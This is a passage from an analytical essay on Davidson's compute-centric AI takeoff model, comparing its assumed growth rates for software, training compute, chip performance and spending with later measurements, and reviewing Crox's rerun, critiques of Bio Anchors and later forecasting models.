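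Someone who distrusts growth theory could instead extrapolate past progress in chips and algorithms. Davidson's model gives the same forecast as long as research keeps growing at its recent rate, and differs only when research speeds up. The extrapolation would then probably underestimate progress, since more people and AI would be doing the research. This is a reasonable argument for predicting faster progress, but how much faster depends on estimates of the returns to research, which are fitted to a fairly short period.

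The assumption about population is less of a problem during takeoff, because most growth in research comes from moving people and money into AI. That shift can't continue forever, and Davidson acknowledges that hardware and software progress will slow once their share of world output stops rising. The slowdown matters most in runs with late dates, where spending may reach its limit before AI can do much of the research.

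### The case for a slow takeoff

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* gives a 40 percent chance of a takeoff longer than five years. Davidson's main reason is that AI may be much better at some tasks than at others. He thinks machines may have automated more than 80 percent of the cognitive tasks people did in 1700, when most people worked in agriculture, even though those machines were nowhere near able to do the rest. AI could likewise take over a fifth of today's tasks by methods that don't lead to AGI.

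Davidson's strongest case for a slow takeoff combines a wide effective FLOP gap with a high AGI training requirement. AI trained only on short tasks might earn trillions of dollars and still be unable to do the rest of the work. Another jump like the one from GPT-2 to GPT-3 might improve it only modestly.

When the AGI requirement and the gap conflict with what AI can already do, the Monte Carlo program keeps the requirement and redraws the gap. Someone with strong evidence for a wide gap should instead keep the gap and raise the requirement, which gives a longer takeoff and a later date. For example, if AI needs at least 1e28 FLOP to do 20 percent of tasks and the gap is six OOMs, AGI needs at least 1e34 FLOP.

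Investment could also grow more slowly than Davidson assumes. Chip factories depend on a complicated supply chain, and new researchers may need years of training before they can contribute. Easy hardware improvements may be running out, and software progress may slow too if new algorithms depend on better chips. Much of the recent progress came from developers using a growing share of the world's chips for a single training run, and that share can't keep growing.

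### Chess, Go and checkers

AI took decades to go from beginner level to beating the best people at board games, which makes a three-year takeoff across most of the economy look too fast. AI Impacts puts the time at about 49 years for chess (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, 2020) and more than 30 years for Go, from before 1987 to 2017 (*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, 2020). Davidson says AI Impacts found a similar pattern in checkers.

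One of Davidson's four possible replies is to accept the evidence and conclude that the effective FLOP gap is near the top of his range and the AGI requirement is correspondingly high. Another is that the gap is narrower for the economy than for games, because AI improves especially quickly around human level or because companies find it hard to automate only part of a job.

He also suggests that the games took so long because programmers used older methods, investment grew slowly and AI didn't help with the research. Evidence from image recognition partly supports this. AI Impacts (2020) found that AI took only three years to go from untrained to trained human level on ImageNet, a standard image-labelling test. But an untrained person can already recognise most everyday objects, so this gap may be much narrower than the gap between a chess beginner and a champion.

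The remaining reply is that very few beginners earn money playing chess, so the relevant range runs from the weakest professional to the best. AI Impacts puts beginners at a rating of about 800 and the highest human rating at 2882. If programs had improved steadily over the 49 years, they would have gained about 42 points a year. At that rate, going from 2500, the rating required for the grandmaster title, to 2882 would have taken nine years. This estimate is rough, but it is close to the eight years Davidson calculates for takeoff without help from AI.

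Schneider-Joseph's objection to evidence from a single field, in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, also applies here. Including amateurs can make the gap look too wide, and ignoring other tasks can make it look too narrow. Comparing games avoids part of the problem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, and by AI Impacts' dates AI became superhuman at Go 20 years later. Tasks in an economy differ far more than two board games do, so this comparison is better evidence for a slow takeoff than the 49 years for chess.

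## The model's inputs against figures measured since 2023

Davidson based the model's growth rates on data that mostly ended by 2022. Since then, algorithms have improved faster than he assumed, and training runs and chip spending have grown faster too. The table converts his rates into yearly multiples, so 1.3x means growth of 30 percent a year.

| Input | Davidson's assumption | Later measurement | Uncertainty |
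|---|---|---|---|
| Software efficiency | 1.3x | About 3x | 1.5x to 60x, depending on the method |
| Computation in the largest training run | About 2x before wake-up, 3x to 5x after it | 5x | 4x to 6x |
| Chip performance per dollar | About 1.3x | 1.49x | No published interval; earlier estimates ran from 1.35x to 1.6x |
| World spending on AI chips | 1.25x after wake-up | About 1.7x | Calculated from two figures without intervals |

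### Software

Davidson assumed that algorithms would double in efficiency every 2.5 years. Epoch AI has since estimated that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is nearly a threefold gain each year. Over five years, software would become four times as efficient at Davidson's rate and about 240 times as efficient with a threefold yearly gain.

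*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) cites two figures similar to Epoch AI's. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about fourfold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the price of a given benchmark performance falls five- to tenfold a year. To separate better algorithms from stronger competition and cheaper chips, the researchers looked only at open models and divided out the fall in hardware prices, which left about threefold a year. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Amodei's figure is a guess and the *Price of Progress* figure measures the cost of running AI, while Davidson's input is about training it.

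Epoch AI's estimate has its own weaknesses. It uses few data points, combines different tests and can't separate better algorithms from better training data. It also covers only 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text, before developers refine the model.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, a gain of 16 to 60 times a year. It uses models from 2023 to 2025, includes the later refinement, and fits a line through the models that reached each level of ability with less training computation than any model before them. This measures how quickly developers reduce the computation needed to match what another developer has already done. They can copy known methods and perhaps train on a larger model's answers, neither of which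 helps anyone reach a new level first. The figure is therefore probably too high for Davidson's purpose.

There is also evidence for a low figure. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2026), tested this by removing important innovations from small models and measuring how much efficiency the models lost. These innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and others they found in the literature explained less than another tenfold. That leaves a factor of more than 200 unexplained, and further experiments suggested that much of it comes from improvements that help more in larger training runs. Anson Ho, first author on Epoch AI's estimate, mostly accepts this point.

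A hundredfold gain over 11 years is about 1.5x a year, not far from Davidson's 1.3x, so his figure may be roughly right for a training run that stays small. The finding also supports Schneider-Joseph's objection to the fixed multiplier and Davidson's concern that software would improve more slowly on a fixed stock of chips.

### Training runs, chips and spending

Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold. In the playground's preset, the largest training run grows only about twofold a year before wake-up, the point at which AI can do 6 percent of cognitive tasks. After wake-up, Davidson's rates give growth of between threefold and fivefold a year, depending on which of his two figures for the share of chips is used. Companies have therefore been expanding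 training about as fast as they do in the model after wake-up. Investors may have reacted before AI reached the threshold, or AI may have already passed it, and the growth rate is consistent with both explanations.

The largest training run doesn't always produce the best AI, though the model assumes it does. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it focused on refining a smaller model.

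Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the cost of training grows 3.5-fold a year and that AI chips deliver 49 percent more performance per dollar each year. Together, these rates imply that training computation grows 5.2-fold a year, close to the measured growth. But Epoch AI earlier estimated that cost grew 2.6-fold a year, so the split between spending and hardware is less certain than the total growth.

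Hardware performance per dollar barely changed from 2023 until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Over a longer period, Epoch AI calculates that Nvidia's GB300 is about 37 times as cost-effective as the P100 of 2016, which is also about 49 percent a year if the two chips are nine years apart. Davidson's hardware input was too low, but by much less than his software input.

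Davidson underestimated chip spending more seriously. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Since performance per dollar improves 1.49-fold a year, this implies that spending grows about 1.7-fold a year. That is about 52 percent as a continuously compounded rate, the measure Davidson uses, and he had said that anything above 40 percent would surprise him. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and early 2026, or about 1.6-fold a year.

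Davidson based his figure partly on how long it takes to build a chip factory. Production of AI chips can grow faster than new factories would allow for a while, because manufacturers can switch existing factories from other chips. Spending could therefore slow again once AI chips take up most of the available factory space. In 2025 the bottlenecks were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the parts of a chip together, rather than the processor dies that chip factories make.

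### Where the largest published run falls on the best-guess scale

The following estimate is arithmetic and not a run of the model. The largest training run with a published estimate is xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5e26 FLOP. To place it on Davidson's scale, we multiply by the improvement in software since 2020:

effective compute = 5e26 FLOP × software gain from 2020 to 2025

In the best-guess run, 20 percent automation needs 1e32 FLOP.

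| Yearly software gain | Gain over five years | Effective compute | Distance below 1e32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3x (Davidson) | 4 | 2e27 | 4.7 OOMs |
| 1.5x (small training runs) | 8 | 4e27 | 4.4 OOMs |
| 3x (Epoch AI) | 243 | 1.2e29 | 2.9 OOMs |
| 4x (Amodei's guess) | 1,024 | 5e29 | 2.3 OOMs |
| 3x until 2023, then 16x (MIRI, low) | 6,900 | 3.5e30 | 1.5 OOMs |
| 3x until 2023, then 60x (MIRI, high) | 97,000 | 5e31 | 0.3 OOMs |

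The choice of software estimate changes the answer by 4.4 OOMs, more than Davidson's effective FLOP gap, and also affects how soon AI would reach the 20 percent level. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year and software threefold, effective compute grows by about 1.2 OOMs a year. The remaining 2.9 OOMs would then take two and a half years, until around the end of 2027. With Davidson's software rate, AI would reach the 20 percent level in about 2031. The best-guess run reaches it in 2039. The 2027 and 2031 dates assume that developers can keep paying for fivefold growth.

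Some developers may have trained larger models without publishing the details. The largest known data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Running for 100 days at 40 percent of its peak speed, it could perform about 5e27 FLOP, ten times the Grok 4 estimate. A training run of that size would add one OOM to every row.

Effective compute also depends on the baseline year. Davidson's report measures it relative to the algorithms of 2020, but the model's website uses those of 2022. At Davidson's rate of software progress, the choice changes effective compute by a factor of only 1.7. If software improves threefold a year, the factor is nine, and the 2022 baseline lowers Grok 4's effective compute to about 1.4e28.

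These comparisons don't measure how much work AI can do, because the 1e32 figure is itself a guess. On the best-guess automation curve, AI with less than 1e30 FLOP can't automate any tasks, and the estimates using Davidson's, Epoch AI's and Amodei's rates are all below that. Anyone who thinks AI could already do some useful share of the economy's work in 2025 has to accept a very high estimate of software progress or lower the model's thresholds.

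### Crox's rerun

John Crox lowered them. In 2025 he reran the playground with newer data and brought full automation forward by more than a decade, with two kinds of change:

| Settings | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Playground preset | 2040 |
| Faster growth in training and research | Late 2034 |
| Lower AGI training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

For faster growth, Crox raised the yearly growth in the share of chips used for training from about 55 to 150 percent. He raised growth in the resources for hardware research from 1 to 14 percent, and set growth in those for software research to 140 percent. He kept Davidson's return of 1.25 in software, so research resources that grow 2.4-fold a year give

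2.4^1.25 ≈ 3

which matches Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain. This assumes that the playground reads 140 percent as 2.4-fold growth. Davidson's report uses continuous rates, in which 140 percent means about fourfold. If the playground does the same, Crox's software improves almost sixfold a year and the 2034 date is too early for the data he meant to enter.

Crox did not change the growth rate of world chip spending, because he thought the AI boom had not yet expanded chip production much. When he tested raising the growth rate after wake-up from 19 to 40 percent, takeoff shortened by only about four months. Davidson's error on chip spending therefore probably matters much less than his error on software.

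Crox bases his lower training requirement on what he judged AI could do in late 2024. He estimated that systems such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet could automate 1 to 10 percent of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5 percent. He put their effective compute at about 1e27 FLOP, using public data on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and guessing the size of the other models from their prices. Davidson expects AI that can do all tasks to need about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1 percent of them. Starting slightly above 1 percent, Crox gets a requirement of 2e32 FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's.

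Crox's evidence for the 2.5 percent includes RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems from METR. The best models of late 2024 scored about as well as human researchers when both had roughly four hours, but people improved much more with more time. These scores are hard to convert into a percentage of all research tasks, and Crox acknowledges that his figure is hard to ground in data.

He also places a share of AI research tasks on a scale that measures shares of all tasks in the economy. In the model's preset, AI that can do 20 percent of research tasks can do only about 6 percent of all tasks. By that ratio, 2.5 percent of research tasks would correspond to less than 1 percent of all tasks, and the requirement would rise to at least 1e33. At about two years per order of magnitude, this would delay full automation by a year or two, which weakens the result but doesn't overturn it.

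Crox's headline date of 2030 doesn't come from the playground. It is the mean of a forecast built around three scenarios, which he calculated in spreadsheets to control growth year by year:

| | Aggressive | Central | Conservative |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research tasks that AI could automate in 2024 | 10% | 2.5% | 1% |
| Distance from 1 to 100 percent automation | 4.5 OOMs | 6 OOMs | 8 OOMs |
| Growth of computation | No slowdown | Slows from 4x to 2.5x a year by 2029 | Slows to 1.5x a year in the early 2030s |
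| Growth of software | No slowdown | Slows slightly from 3x a year | 1.5x a year throughout |
| Full automation | End of 2026 | 2027 to 2028 | 2035 to 2036 |

The spreadsheets leave out AI's help with research until about a year before full automation. A narrower gap also makes full automation arrive earlier in the spreadsheets, rather than later as in the playground, because Crox calculates the AGI requirement by adding the gap to what AI could do in 2024.

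With the preset, automation rises from 20 to 100 percent between about 2036 and 2040, while with Crox's changes that period starts in 2026 and lasts two to three years. In his updated run, effective compute grows by about ten orders of magnitude in the two years around full automation, mostly after it is reached. Crox points out that training in the model seems to happen instantly, while real developers spend months on each new AI, so the final acceleration is probably too fast.

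In his central scenario, companies train the AI of 2027 in data centres that cost about $10 billion. He agreed with a reader who suggested this was too low, but added that GPT-4.5 cost only about $400 million to train, by Epoch AI's estimate, while OpenAI spent $7 billion on computing in 2024. If a single run uses about 5 percent of a company's computing budget, data centres can cost far more than he expected without making the largest run much bigger.

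### What went wrong in Bio Anchors

Scott Alexander used Crox's comparison to examine both Davidson's model and its predecessor in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He reports that Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch AI's data show 10.7-fold growth. Their estimates for spending and the price of computation were close. They did not account for developers training for longer, and they expected algorithms to improve by 30 percent a year, while the measured figure was 200 percent.

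On a logarithmic scale, the software error accounts for about three quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7. Alexander's conclusion that one bad estimate was enough to ruin the forecast fits Cotra's model better than Davidson's. Crox calculates that effective compute grows only 2.5-fold a year under the playground's preset, and the preset's training runs grow about twofold, compared with fivefold in the latest measurement. On those figures, Davidson underestimated both software progress and the growth of training runs by about the same amount.

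Cotra took her software estimate mainly from the image-recognition study that Davidson later used, which measured how little compute newer models needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 model. She wrote that she had spent less time on this input than on any other major part of her model. According to Alexander, later research found that measured progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Matching AlexNet had become an easy task, and frontier developers were working on much harder ones.

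When Crox enters Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, they alone move the date only to late 2034. The 2030 date that Alexander attributes to them also depends on Crox's lower training requirement. This matters because Alexander thinks Cotra's training requirements have held up well. He argues that her highest and lowest biological comparisons cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one, a human brain that plans over hours to days, barely changes her forecast. But the middle estimate can still be wrong even if the extremes cancel out, and Crox had to lower Davidson's version of it by nearly four orders of magnitude to get a date in the 2020s.

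Schneider-Joseph raised a more basic problem in a comment that Alexander highlighted in *Open Thread 422*. Cotra estimated that AI algorithms in 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain, give or take one. Her reference points included comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves. Most of her comparisons had nothing to do with the state of AI in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later.

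This is a serious problem for the model, because its training requirement is supposed to describe 2020 algorithms. An error of 20 years in the date of the algorithms would change the requirement by about 2.4 OOMs at Cotra's rate of progress, and by about 9.5 OOMs at threefold a year. Faster software progress therefore brings the arrival date forward, but also makes the model's most important input harder to trust.

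Alexander also repeats a criticism by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that Cotra used single values for software and hardware growth when she should have used ranges. Partly as a result, she gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Davidson's Monte Carlo run does vary these inputs, but it still gives only about an 11 percent chance of full automation before 2030.

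### Later models

Epoch AI's GATE keeps the link between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can do, but drops the preset investment rates. It projects investment, automation and world output over time. The AI Futures Project's model, which estimates arrival dates for the Automated Coder, also keeps a threshold in effective compute but leaves out most of the wider economy.

Davidson's 2025 work on software-driven acceleration starts with AI that has fully automated AI research, a point near the end of the takeoff model. It keeps that model's diminishing returns to research but drops its 20 percent milestone. It estimates how much software progress could follow and how quickly, so it gives no arrival date to compare with 2043.

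Trammell's objection to unlimited parallel research applies especially to models of this last period. In a July 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, he argues that even millions of automated researchers could be held back by the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and combining their work.
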